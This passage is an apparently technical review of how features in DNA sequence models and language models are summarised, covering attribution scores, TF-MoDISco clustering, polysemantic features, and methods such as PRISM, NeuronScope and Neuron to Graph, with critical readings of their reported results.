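Suppose a network gives an output of 0.9 for a sequence containing TGAC. Replacing the T with C gives 0.5, and replacing it with A or G gives 0.1. Subtracting the average of the four outputs, 0.4, from each gives 0.5 for T, 0.1 for C and −0.3 for A and G. The attribution score of this position is 0.5, the value for the letter actually present. The other three are hypothetical scores, and here they suggest that C can partly substitute for T. Tseng and colleagues use this calculation. For a sequence of L letters, it requires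 3L altered sequences and produces a table of 4 × L scores.

Other methods are faster. Gradient methods score all positions in a single pass back through the network by calculating how steeply the output rises or falls with each input number. DeepLIFT compares the network's response to a sequence with its response to a reference, such as a shuffled version of the same sequence. The reference can change the scores considerably, and there is no agreed way to choose one, according to Wang and colleagues.

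Attribution scores depend on every layer, so a motif that the network assembles from fragments can appear whole in them. They also give evidence about whether the model uses the pattern for its output, which a filter's logo cannot do. But they describe the whole network, not any one feature. To study a single feature this way, the analyst has to treat its activation as the output and calculate how each letter affects it.

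In silico mutagenesis can miss redundant motifs. If a sequence contains two copies of TGAC and either is enough for a high output, changing one copy makes no difference. Both copies then get scores near zero, although the network relies on the motif.

### Clustering the scores with TF-MoDISco

An attribution map covers one sequence, so finding a motif means comparing thousands of them. The standard program for this is TF-MoDISco. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe version 0.5.6.5, which works as follows:

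1. Add up the attribution scores in a sliding window and keep windows whose totals stand out from noise. The noise level comes from shuffled sequences or from a curve fitted to the low scores. By default, between 3% and 20% of windows pass. The program extends the best ones on both sides and calls the resulting stretches seqlets.
2. If the network has several outputs, sort the seqlets by which outputs they raise or lower.
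3. Compare the seqlets with one another, first by the short words they contain and then, for the closest candidates, letter by letter at many offsets and in both orientations.
4. Group similar seqlets into clusters.
5. Within each cluster, start from the seqlet with the highest total score, add the others one at a time at their best offset, and average each column.
6. Trim the edges, repeat the clustering once, split clusters that seem to contain two motifs, and merge clusters that seem to contain the same one.

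The letter-by-letter comparison in step 3 uses a measure that Shrikumar and colleagues call continuous Jaccard similarity. For two rows of scores x and y it is

J(x, y) = Σ min(|xᵢ|, |yᵢ|) sign(xᵢ) sign(yᵢ) / Σ max(|xᵢ|, |yᵢ|)

They chose the new measure because an ordinary correlation gives too much weight to a single large score. Their example is the row (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1). Its correlation is 0.98 with a row that keeps only the 4 and is zero elsewhere, and 0.87 with a row that replaces the 4 with a zero and matches at the other six positions. The new measure reverses the order, giving 4/11 for the first comparison and 7/11 for the second.

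Each final cluster yields an ordinary position probability matrix and a contribution weight matrix, which contains the average attribution scores. In the earlier example of a response to TGA alone, the C that usually follows TGA in the data will have a high probability in the first matrix but should have a score close to zero in the second.

The current version is a rewrite called *tfmodisco-lite*, which accepts attribution scores from any method and any model. On one data set with 100,000 seqlets, the original program took 5 hours and 35 GB of memory, while version 2.0.0 of the rewrite took a little over 1.5 hours and 8 GB. The rewrite's results can differ slightly from the original's because of bug fixes and a change in how it sorts. According to the piwheels page for *modisco-lite*, version 2.0.0 was released in September 2022 and version 2.4.0 in June 2025.

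The speed matters because the number of seqlets has grown. *ChromBPNet*, which describes a network for predicting how open DNA is at each position, reports runs with a million seqlets. The program also works for RNA. *The periphery of nuclear speckles defines a spatially and temporally regulated compartment* applies it to a model of RNAs that keep some of their introns, the stretches that cells normally cut out, and compares the resulting motifs with those of known RNA-binding proteins.

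### What the averaging still assumes

TF-MoDISco changes which windows go into a matrix and how much each letter counts, but step 5 is still an average over aligned columns. TF-MoDISco places each seqlet at one offset and does not allow gaps, so if the two halves of a motif occur at varying distances, it must form a separate cluster for each distance or one half will blur. The average also hides dependence between columns, as any such matrix does.

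Schreiber (2023), who wrote the faster version of TF-MoDISco, claimed in a conference abstract that the method overcomes many problems of position weight matrices, including variable spacing and the assumption of linearity, because it returns clusters of seqlets. This is fair for the full output, which includes the individual seqlets of each cluster, so an analyst can look for linked letters or count the spacings. It does not apply to the averaged logo, which is often all a paper prints.

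The program's thresholds determine whether a cluster contains a single pattern. Step 6 provisionally divides each large cluster in two and keeps the halves apart if the correlation between their averages is below 0.8. If two eight-letter patterns differ in one letter and every letter has the same score, their correlation over those eight columns is 0.83, so they stay together. If they differ in two letters, the correlation is 0.67 and the program can separate them.

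Rare patterns can also be absorbed into the matrices of other patterns. The program dissolves clusters of fewer than 30 seqlets and moves each seqlet to the most similar remaining cluster if their similarity is above 0.2. TGAC and CGAG have a similarity of 0.33 if only the letters present count and all count equally. Twenty seqlets with CGAG could therefore end up in the TGAC matrix, where they would look like a slight tolerance for other letters at both ends.

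The largest assumption is that the attribution scores are right. Tseng and colleagues trained a network on artificial sequences with two known motifs, then scored the same five sequences by in silico mutagenesis, a gradient method and a variant of DeepLIFT. The network had near-perfect accuracy, but the motifs were hard to locate from any of the scores. The methods sometimes differed on whether a true motif raised or lowered the output.

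A review by Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, gives two reasons for such noise. The network's output can change erratically between similar sequences even when its predictions are accurate on average, because training rewards accuracy and not smoothness. Gradients also measure the effect of changes that can't occur in DNA, such as adding some G at a position without removing the letter already there. *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* applies a common correction, which subtracts the average of the four scores at each position from each score.

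Averaging many seqlets reduces random noise, but it cannot remove an error that recurs at every copy of a motif. Koo and Eddy point out that the clustered motifs, like filter logos, do not show how the network combines motifs to reach a prediction.

### Networks built to have readable filters

The other approach is to design the network so that its filters have to hold whole motifs. Nagai and colleagues conclude that first-layer filters do not reliably learn motifs unless the design strongly favours it. They name two design choices that do this, the large pool size used in Koo and Eddy's experiment and a steeper activation function.

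Most networks use an activation function that only replaces negative sums with zero. If a filter adds 1 for every letter that matches TGAC, a perfect match has an activation of 4 and a window with two wrong letters has 2, so the perfect match is twice as strong. With an exponential activation function, it is e², or about 7.4, times as strong. Partial matches in random sequence therefore contribute much less, and a filter is more useful if it holds the complete motif. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* uses a deep network that normally spreads motifs over several filters, and notes that its first-layer filters hold robust motifs when they have exponential activations.

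*ExplaiNN* combines the exponential function with a simpler design. It consists of many small networks, each with a single filter, and its prediction is a weighted sum of their outputs. The weights show how much each motif counts, but a sum limits what the network can learn. Suppose a protein binds when motifs A and B occur together or when C and D do, but not with any other pair. In a weighted sum, the scores of AB and CD have the same total as those of AC and BD, so AB and CD cannot both be above the threshold for binding while AC and BD are both below it. Tseng and colleagues prove this limitation and built ARGMINN partly to avoid it. Its later layers can represent such combinations.

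ARGMINN's filters remain readable because training penalizes filters that respond to the same letters. The penalty is based on the filter with the strongest activation at each position. If another filter is active nearby and the two have weights over the same letters, the penalty grows with the second filter's activation and the size of those weights. Training can still produce overlapping filters if they improve predictions enough, and it can split a long motif down the middle between two filters without a penalty. When Tseng and colleagues added the penalty to an ordinary convolutional network, its filters also showed clear, distinct motifs.

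On six artificial data sets, ARGMINN was more accurate than both an ordinary network and ExplaiNN. On five real data sets, it was about as accurate as the ordinary network, with an AUROC slightly higher on one and at most 0.009 lower on the other four. Tseng and colleagues suggest that real DNA contains other useful signals, such as the proportion of G and C, that an ordinary network can use but a network restricted to motifs cannot.

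### Filters and attribution compared

The same paper contains one of the few direct comparisons between motifs from filters and motifs from attribution scores. Tseng and colleagues ran TF-MoDISco on the ordinary network and also made logos of its first-layer filters, so the first two columns below describe the same network. Similarity is −log₁₀ of Tomtom's q-value, and higher is better. SPI1 is a transcription factor whose motif they planted in one of the artificial data sets.

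| | Ordinary network, filters | Ordinary network, TF-MoDISco | ExplaiNN, filters | ARGMINN, filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the SPI1 motif | 1.6 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 10.9 |
| Times SPI1 was found | 4 | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Motifs with no relevant match, 11 data sets | 34 | 142 | 25 | 9 |

On the artificial data, TF-MoDISco matched each of the 11 planted motifs more closely than the ordinary filters did. Koo and Eddy's argument predicts this, because the ordinary network had three convolutional layers before its first pooling step, so its first layer did not need to learn whole motifs.

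The result reverses for data on open DNA from three human cell lines, where the ordinary filters gave the better match for eight of 14 relevant motifs, TF-MoDISco gave the better match for one, and both missed the other five. The settings may partly explain this, since Tseng and colleagues limited TF-MoDISco to 10,000 seqlets, compared with a million in ChromBPNet's large runs.

The counts in the last row favour filters because each network had only 8 or 20 of them and could not report more motifs than that, whereas TF-MoDISco has no such limit. On one data set it reported 41 motifs with no relevant match. ARGMINN's developers also made the comparison themselves and had an interest in the outcome. *F-MoDA*, which presents a competing program for clustering attribution scores, also claims that TF-MoDISco reports many redundant and false motifs. It claims that its own program reports fewer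 of both and matches the true motifs more closely, but this result also comes from its developers' own test.

Summaries of individual filters can also use attribution. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) calculates how much each input letter contributes to the output through one unit. It then aligns the windows with the highest contributions and counts their letters, weighted by contribution instead of activation.

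Researchers still have to choose which units to look at. In one run of a simulation with eight true motifs, five of the eight top-ranked units were ones the paper classes as shortcuts. Testing statistically whether each unit carried information about the outcome instead found the right eight units, one for each motif.

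## What happens when one feature responds to several patterns?

Researchers call a feature polysemantic if it responds to more than one pattern. A single matrix for such a feature combines the patterns and gives high scores to mixtures that may never activate it. The usual remedy is to sort the activating windows into groups and summarise each group separately, but the number of groups depends on the method as well as the feature.

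### Two patterns or one with dependent positions

Suppose a feature activates on AA and TT but not on AT or TA, and the analyst collects equal numbers of AA and TT windows. Each column of the matrix is then half A and half T. With a uniform background, both letters score log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit in both columns, so AA, TT, AT and TA all get the highest score, 2 bits, even though AT and TA never activate the feature. A feature that activates equally on all four would have the same matrix.

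Longer patterns make the problem worse. If a feature responds to two eight-letter patterns that differ at every position, 2⁸ = 256 sequences tie for the highest score, but only two of them activate it. If a feature activates on any doubled letter (AA, CC, GG or TT), each letter makes up a quarter of both columns. The logo is blank and every sequence scores zero, although the feature does not activate on 12 of the 16 possible pairs.

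The matrix leaves out the mutual information between columns, which measures how much the letter in one column reveals about the letter in another:

M = Σ p(a, b) log₂( p(a, b) / ( p(a) p(b) ) )

Here p(a, b) is the share of windows with letter a in the first column and b in the second. *Combining phylogenetic footprinting with motif models incorporating intra-motif dependencies* uses this measure for neighbouring bases in binding sites. It ranges from 0 bits when the bases are independent to 2 bits when one base fully determines the other. The doubled-letter feature reaches 2 bits, but the AA/TT feature has only 1 bit because two letters occur. Small samples inflate the figure by roughly 9/(2N ln 2) bits for N windows when all four letters are common, which is 0.81 bits for eight windows but less than 0.01 for a thousand.

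The AA/TT feature can be described equally well as responding to two patterns, AA and TT, or to one pattern with dependent positions, in which an A or a T is followed by the same letter. Both descriptions cover exactly the same windows, so counts can't distinguish them. In longer windows, mutual information between columns can help distinguish the two cases. Two unrelated patterns create mutual information between most pairs of columns, while one pattern with a single linked pair creates it only between those two columns.

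A first-layer filter cannot behave like the AA/TT feature. It adds one weight for the base at each position, so its scores for AA and TT add up to the same total as its scores for AT and TA. If AA and TT both pass a threshold, AT or TA must pass it too. The feature in the example must therefore come from a deeper layer or a sparse autoencoder.

Biologists have long tried to add the missing dependencies between positions to the matrix. *Application of alternative de novo motif recognition models* (Tsukanov, Levitsky and Merkulova, 2021) names two recent models that include them, BaMM and InMoDe. The difficulty is that each dependency adds values to estimate. A matrix for an eight-letter pattern has 24 free values, three per column. Each linked pair of positions adds nine, so linking the seven neighbouring pairs adds 63 and linking all 28 pairs adds 252.

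According to *Automated incorporation of pairwise dependency in transcription factor binding site prediction* (Omidi, Zavolan and colleagues, 2017), models limited to neighbouring positions are easy to use but miss dependencies between distant ones. Models that allow any dependency tend to overfit, meaning they fit accidents of the sample. *Inferring intra-motif dependencies of DNA binding sites from ChIP-seq data* (Eggeling, Roos and colleagues, 2015) gives the same warning about richer models. Overfitting is less of a problem for a DNA network, since an analyst can run as many sequences through it as needed. It is severe for text because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table for one pair of positions has 2.5 billion entries, so grouping the windows is more practical.

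### Phrases that nobody writes

The fullest demonstration in text used networks far simpler than today's language models. In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) trained convolutional networks to classify customer reviews as positive or negative. The networks represented each word by 50 numbers and used filters two, three or four words wide. For each filter, max-pooling kept only the highest-scoring phrase in the review.

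A filter's score for a phrase is a sum with one term for each word, so Jacovi and colleagues could split it into one score per word position. This gives a table with an entry for every word at every position. The table resembles a PSSM, but its entries come directly from the filter's weights instead of from counts. Choosing the best word at each position gives the highest-scoring phrase possible. They compared it with the highest-scoring phrase that occurs in real text. Three filters from a network trained on reviews of electronic products show the difference:

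| Best real phrase | Score by position | Total | Best word at each position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poorly designed junk | 5.47, 0.97, 0.87 | 7.31 | poorly displaying landfill | 10.28 |
| still working perfect | 1.58, 1.22, 3.62 | 6.42 | saves delight invaluable | 9.00 |
| a mediocre product | 0.35, 3.11, 3.45 | 6.91 | began mediocre product | 8.42 |

On average across this network's filters, the best real phrase scored 30% below the best possible one. Real phrases almost never scored high at every position. For example, "poorly designed junk" gets three quarters of its score from its first word.

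Some high entries in the table also have little effect in practice. For the filter in the second row, "england" scores 3.09 in the third position, while "great" scores 2.65. Jacovi and colleagues discuss a similar entry, "crt" in the first position. They explain that if a word rarely occurs next to other high-scoring words, phrases containing it seldom survive max-pooling, so training does little to correct its score. A reader who ranked the words in each column would mistake these accidental scores for evidence of what the filter detects.

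The phrase "poorly displaying landfill" would activate the filter more strongly than any phrase in the reviews, so the table describes the filter accurately, though it is misleading about the text the filter normally processes. In the AA/TT case, by contrast, the matrix misdescribes the feature itself.

### Grouping phrases by their position scores

Jacovi and colleagues tested two explanations for the low scores within good phrases. The first is that one filter detects several kinds of phrase, and each kind depends on different positions.

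They began by discarding phrases that probably did not affect the prediction. Max-pooling passes on each filter's best match in every review, even if that match is poor, so they gave each filter a threshold. A filter's output favours either the positive or the negative class, and the purity of a threshold is the share of values at or above it for which the network predicted that class. They chose the lowest threshold with a purity of 0.75. In the network for film reviews, setting values below the thresholds to zero removed about 44% of all values and slightly improved accuracy. One filter lost 99.99% of its values, so a list of its top phrases would have described something the network barely uses.

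They then clustered the remaining phrases by their position scores, using the mean-shift algorithm. It moves each point towards the densest region nearby and groups the points that end up together. The analyst sets a distance called the bandwidth, which largely determines the number of clusters, rather than choosing that number directly.

One filter from a network trained on Yelp reviews of businesses had two clusters of phrases. The larger cluster held 83% of the phrases, including "was super intriguing", "am so grateful" and "also well worth", and its average scores at the three positions were 0.75, 1.97 and 2.79. The other 17% included "go wrong pairing" and "go wrong when", and their average scores were 2.87, 2.17 and 0.12. The averages for all the phrases together would be 1.11, 2.00 and 2.34, which are similar to the larger cluster's and don't reveal the smaller one.

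"Go wrong" activates a positive filter because Yelp reviewers nearly always write "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong". "Go" and "wrong" have high scores in the filter's weights, so the cluster reflects a real property of the filter. The phrase's connection with praise comes from the reviews. In other text, the filter would also activate on complaints about things that go wrong.

As with the earlier filters, phrases that mix words from both clusters score even higher. The published word scores add up to 13.93 for "go wrong intriguing" and 10.01 for "was super intriguing", but reviewers don't write the first phrase. The two clusters stay separate because ordinary English lacks the mixed phrases that would connect them. The method groups phrases by the position of their important words, not by meaning, so it would put two unrelated kinds of phrase in the same cluster if both had a strong third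 word. Jacovi and colleagues claim that filters often detect several kinds of phrase, but this filter is their only published clustering example.

### Words that switch a filter off

The second explanation is that some positions serve mainly to exclude certain words. To find these words, Jacovi and colleagues searched for phrases that differed from high-scoring ones by one word but scored below the threshold. They call these phrases negative n-grams.

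For one filter in the network for electronics reviews, "is surprisingly good" scores 9.42 and "is not good" scores 1.70. The phrase "'m really pleased" scores 9.50, with 1.86 from "really" and 7.64 from the other two words. Replacing "really" with "not", which contributes −3.4, reduces the total to 4.24. The filter's threshold must be above 4.66, the highest score among its listed negative n-grams.

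Jacovi and colleagues separate such cases from phrases like "'m really upset", which scores 3.31 and fails mainly because it lacks a strong word such as "pleased". They remove the negative scores from a failed phrase and check whether the rest would pass the threshold. If it would, the phrase failed because of a word that counts against it.

A table of activating inputs cannot show this difference. It contains only phrases that activated the feature, so "not" is missing from the middle column, along with most of the vocabulary. If "not" makes up 0.5% of the text, it would appear on average only about once in a given column of 200 windows, so its absence from a sample that size means little. With more windows the absence becomes reliable, but it still does not show whether the word lowers the score or just fails to raise it enough.

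Jacovi and colleagues therefore propose summarizing a filter with a list instead of a matrix. The list gives the class that the filter supports, its threshold, and the purity and coverage of that threshold. It also gives the top phrases for each cluster, with their position scores and negative n-grams. This works because the score of a first-layer filter splits exactly into one part per word. The scores of features deep inside a language model do not split this way, so later methods group texts or descriptions of texts instead.

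### PRISM

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, describe each feature of a language model with five short phrases instead of one. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on web text, cut into excerpts of 512 tokens, and average the feature's activation over each excerpt. From the top 1% of excerpts, take 1,000 spread evenly across the ranking.
2. Convert each excerpt into a vector with a sentence encoder, a network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar content. Sort the vectors into five clusters with k-means, which puts each one in the cluster with the nearest average.
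3. Take the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation in each cluster, mark the tokens with the highest activations, and have a large language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, write a short description of what they share.

An earlier catalogue labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, as possibly responding to a single concept. But PRISM's descriptions of the neuron include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

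To score a description, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts that fit it, and compared the feature's average activation on these with its activation on 1,000 random texts. The scores in the table are AUROCs for telling the two kinds of text apart, so guessing gives 0.5. They tested about 60 features in each of four models, using neurons from GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and sparse-autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models.

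| | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-2 Small | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of feature | Neuron | Neuron | Autoencoder | Autoencoder |
| Best of PRISM's five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Average of PRISM's five descriptions | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Best method with one description | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the first row of scores, but the best of five attempts has an advantage over a single attempt even if all of them are guesses. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports a control experiment that gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions belonging to other neurons. These wrong descriptions averaged 0.52, but the best of five scored 0.65, about the same as the 0.64 of the rival method, which had one attempt per neuron. PRISM's best-of-five score of 0.85 is well above the control, so its best descriptions contain information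 about these neurons. Its average of 0.65 is no better than the rival's score. For Llama, the average of 0.52 means that a typical description hardly predicts the neuron's activation.

The comparison for GPT-2 XL also probably contains a copying error. One single-description method has the same reported results for GPT-2 XL as for GPT-2 Small, with a score of 0.53 and 11.86% of features responding more to matching texts than to random ones. That percentage is 7 out of 59, which fits the 59 features tested in GPT-2 Small but not the 60 tested in GPT-2 XL. The method's true score for GPT-2 XL is therefore unknown.

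PRISM performs worst on the autoencoder features. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons can be interpreted more reliably than these features. The averaging in the first step could be part of the reason. If one token in an excerpt has an activation of 50 and the rest have zero, the average is about 0.1. An excerpt with 100 tokens at an activation of 1 has an average of 0.2 and ranks higher. For a feature that is active on only a few tokens, PRISM may therefore select excerpts with many weak activations and miss excerpts with a single strong activation. This would also help explain why other methods score higher on Gemma Scope under the same test.

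PRISM also gives each feature a polysemanticity score, which is the average similarity between its five descriptions. A low score is meant to show that the feature responds to several concepts. In a study with seven people and eight features, human ratings mostly agreed with the scores. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38. But wrong descriptions also tend to differ from one another. In Llama, the descriptions were often about as similar as randomly chosen ones, and they predicted activations poorly. A low score there could come from bad descriptions as easily as from a feature that responds to several concepts.

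### NeuronScope

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) group sentences about the inputs instead of the inputs themselves. They collect texts that strongly activate a neuron and have the language model GPT-4o write several broad explanations of what the texts have in common. GPT-4o then breaks these explanations into sentences with one condition each, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". The researchers group sentences with similar meanings using the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN, and use the most central sentence of each group as a description.

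In the last stage, GPT-4o rewrites each description in up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round. A separate language model predicts the neuron's activations from each candidate. The selected candidate is the one whose predictions have the highest Pearson correlation with the real activations, where 1 means perfect linear agreement and 0 means none.

Liu and colleagues tested four layers in each of three models and chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. The table gives the range of the layer averages.

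| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. The version without rewriting already splits the explanations into the same groups, so this comparison measures the effect of rewriting but not of splitting. Liu and colleagues also show descriptions side by side with those from an outside method, but they give no scores for that comparison. Some of the gain from rewriting may come from choosing candidates by their score on held-out text, since the paper does not describe a separate set of texts for the final measurement.

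The number of descriptions depends on what GPT-4o wrote, which can be wrong. In one example from the paper, the first explanation of a Llama neuron connected it with words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation. One of the six refers to double curly braces with unusual or missing content. Excerpts elsewhere in the paper use double curly braces to mark the tokens that activated the neuron, so GPT-4o probably mistook the highlighting for part of the text and listed it as one of the neuron's meanings.

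NeuronScope can also give three descriptions of what is arguably one pattern. The outside method described another Llama neuron as responding to brand names and similar identifiers, such as "homedepot" and "americanstandard". NeuronScope lists three meanings for it: the core part of a compound word in a domain name, brand names formed by joining words, and words joined in the style of programming code. All three could be examples of words joined without spaces.

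### How many groups to allow

Splitting a feature's windows into groups makes the summaries sharper even when there are no distinct patterns to separate. For example, a feature that activates equally on AA, AT, TA and TT has a matrix with 2 bits of information. If an analyst splits the windows by their first letter, each group's matrix has 3 bits, 2 from the fixed first column and 1 from the second, so the logos look more specific even though the feature hasn't changed.

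If the columns are independent, splitting the windows into k groups can raise the average information by at most log₂ k bits, apart from sampling error. This limit is 1 bit for two groups and 2.3 bits for five. Separating AA from TT into two groups raises the information by 2 bits, from 2 to 4, so those columns must be dependent.

More groups also leave fewer windows in each. With 40 windows of DNA, the small-sample correction is about 0.05 bits per column, but with five groups of eight it is 0.27 bits. When Kopf and colleagues increased the number of clusters for GPT-2 XL, a text model, the best description of each feature improved, partly because there were more descriptions to choose from, but the average one got worse. According to the appendix of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, coherent patterns broke up into "statistically indistinguishable subclusters". Too few clusters can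 merge different patterns, and Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number cannot guarantee that the descriptions include all of a feature's main concepts.

Other methods set the number of groups separately for each feature, as TF-MoDISco does for DNA with its similarity thresholds. *SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) does this for image models and criticises preset numbers. *DPMI* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) fits a statistical model that can add groups as the data require, then combines the number of groups and the distance between them into an index. On an artificial benchmark, the rank correlation between this index and the true degree of polysemanticity was 0.755. In a small network trained on modular arithmetic, where Gupta and Kumar could derive the true degree independently, the correlation was only 0.255. That is too large to be chance, but too weak for the index to determine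 how many patterns a particular neuron responds to.

### When the groups come from the corpus

Even well-separated groups may come from the data rather than the feature. In the earlier example, a feature responds only to TGA. If TGA is usually followed by C in promoters and by T elsewhere, clustering will produce two clean patterns, TGAC and TGAT. Changing the last letter in these windows would not change the activation, which would show that the feature responds to only one pattern.

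PRISM is especially prone to this problem because its sentence encoder receives all 512 tokens of an excerpt, with no indication of which ones activated the feature. A feature that responds to commas could have one cluster of recipes and another of court judgments. The marked tokens in the third step can partly correct this. For one Gemma Scope feature, all five descriptions referred to time and differed only in context, and PRISM's high similarity score correctly indicated a single concept. Without the marked tokens, the descriptions might have described the excerpts' topics. Clustering random excerpts from the same corpus would be a further check, since any groups that also appear there probably have little to do with the feature.

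## What can replace the matrix for language models?

A matrix works poorly for text because there are too many different words, and the important ones rarely appear at the same position from one example to the next. Researchers have therefore tried other formats, including trees of token sequences, short formal patterns written by a language model, and rules extracted from a network's weights.

### Too many words and no fixed columns

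A matrix for a 19-letter DNA window has 76 cells, while a matrix for a five-token window with a vocabulary of 50,000 has 250,000 cells. Analysts of language models often have about 20 activating texts per feature. One five-token window from each of 20 texts gives 100 tokens, which leaves at least 249,900 cells empty. A thousand DNA windows give an average of 250 observations per cell, but reaching that average for text would take 12.5 million activating windows.

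With so many empty cells, the scores are not very informative. Suppose a feature responds to colour words, and the 20 windows include "red" and "blue" but not "green". With pseudocounts equal to one extra window, split according to background frequency, "green" scores −4.39, as do "parliament" and every other word missing from that column. A word that appears once and has a background frequency of one in 50,000 scores 11.2. Because the matrix treats words as unrelated symbols, finding "red" and "blue" in the windows does not raise the score of "green".

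Information content fails too. If all 50,000 tokens are equally common, a column can carry up to log₂(50,000) = 15.6 bits. Twenty random windows would probably have 20 different tokens in a column, each with a share of 1/20, and the formula then gives 11.3 bits for a column with no pattern. The usual small-sample correction doesn't fix this. For 50,000 symbols and N windows it is 49,999/(2N ln 2), which is about 1,800 bits for 20 windows, over a hundred times the maximum for a column.

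The other problem is alignment. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) describe a feature in GPT-2 small that activates on "then" after an earlier "If". The texts that activate it most strongly include "If that's his attitude, then", "If a funeral home is not moving the body, then" and "If you want to take the risk, then". In these, "If" comes 5, 10 and 8 places before "then", counting words and commas. A five-token window ending at "then" would exclude "If" in all three texts, and a window long enough to include it would spread it over three columns.

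Some features can be summarized with a list of n-grams. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) counts the different n-grams needed to cover at least 95% of a neuron's activations. If 60% of a neuron's activations are on "the" and 35% on "a", two single tokens are enough. Larger models had lower counts, at least in the lower half of their layers. But a list of n-grams handles "If" and "then" as poorly as a matrix does, because every different clause between the two words makes a new n-gram.

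### Neuron to Graph

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) still listed sequences but removed the tokens that don't matter. They worked with a six-layer language model whose activation function discourages many neurons in a layer from being active at once, which tends to make each neuron easier to interpret. For each neuron, they used the 20 training texts that activated it most, each 1,024 tokens long.

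Take an invented neuron that activates on "except" in a text containing "everyone in the room except". The method has four steps:

1. Cut the context. Find the token with the highest activation, here "except", and start with that token alone. Add the preceding tokens back one at a time until the activation reaches half of its value in the full text. If the full text gives 8 and "except" alone gives 1, the method keeps adding tokens. Suppose it reaches 6 on adding "everyone" and stops there.
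2. Mask each remaining token with a padding token and run the model again. A token's importance is 1 − (masked activation / original activation). If masking "everyone" lowers the activation from 6 to 1, its importance is 0.83. If masking "room" lowers it to 5.4, the importance of "room" is 0.1.
3. Replace each important token with likely substitutes from DistilBERT, a small model that fills in missing words. Keep a substitute, such as "nobody", if the activation stays above half.
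4. Store each sequence as a path in a tree, starting from the activating token and working backwards. Important tokens keep their identity, and the others become wildcards that match any token. The path here is "except", three wildcards, then "everyone".

The importance formula in step 2 comes from an earlier paper on the method, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which used a cutoff of 0.75. The later paper prints the fraction upside down. With the numbers above, the printed formula would give "everyone" an importance of −5, so code that followed it would discard the most important word.

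To predict activations on new text, a program starts at each token and works backwards through the tree. If it completes a path, it returns the activation stored there, as a fraction of the neuron's maximum. Otherwise it returns zero. In a matrix, a high-scoring token at one position can make up for a low-scoring one at another, but in the tree every important token on a path must be present.

The tree can also represent some dependencies that a matrix loses. The earlier feature that activates only on AA and TT gets one path for each. The tree can keep unrelated patterns separate without a preset number of clusters. Foote and colleagues show one neuron whose graph has three disconnected parts, for phrases in Dutch, English and Swedish.

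Each wildcard matches exactly one token, so the path above would miss "everyone in the dining room except", which has four words in between. Foote and colleagues leave wildcards out of their drawings and describe this as abstracting away the distance. For example, one neuron in layer 4 responds after the phrase "category: reptiles" if the token "idae", as in "Gekkonidae", occurs somewhere earlier. The drawing appears to allow any distance, but the tree needs a separate path for each distance in the examples. Step 3 doesn't add new distances, because it replaces tokens without inserting or deleting any.

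### How much context a neuron needs

Foote and colleagues built a tree for each neuron from 10 of its 20 texts and tested the tree on the other 10. They counted a neuron as active if its activation was at least half of its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted activations that were real, and recall is the share of real activations that the tree predicted.

They compared the trees with two simpler tables. The single-token table predicts an activation at any token that activated the neuron in the first ten texts. The 5-gram table also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

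| Layer | Neuron to Graph: precision, recall | Single token: precision, recall | 5-gram: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67, 0.84 | 0.45, 0.89 | 0.97, 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.71 | 0.23, 0.82 | 0.91, 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.38, 0.68 | 0.20, 0.81 | 0.86, 0.26 |

In layer 0, single tokens predict 89% of the activations, but more than half of their predictions are wrong, so the neurons depend on context even in the first layer. The 5-gram table is almost always right when it makes a prediction, but it misses 87% of the activations because most of them follow five-token sequences that do not appear in the first ten texts. Usually only some of those five tokens matter. The tree keeps only the important ones, and its precision is 22 points higher than that of single tokens, while its recall is only five points lower. Its precision is still 30 points below that of the 5-gram table, so it also drops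 some context that the neuron depends on. One reason could be that the rule in step 1 stops adding tokens once the activation reaches half.

By layer 5, about three in five of the tree's predictions are wrong. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to neurons that respond to more abstract concepts, which can be expressed in more ways than ten texts can cover. They also found that neurons in later layers need longer context. When they removed preceding tokens one at a time, activation fell sooner in later layers.

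The trees would probably do worse on ordinary text. All the test texts came from each neuron's top 20, so they resemble the texts used to build the tree and give it few chances to predict an activation in an unrelated setting. The earlier paper also reports higher precision, 0.74 in layer 0 and 0.45 in layer 5, but only for a random sample of 50 neurons per layer.

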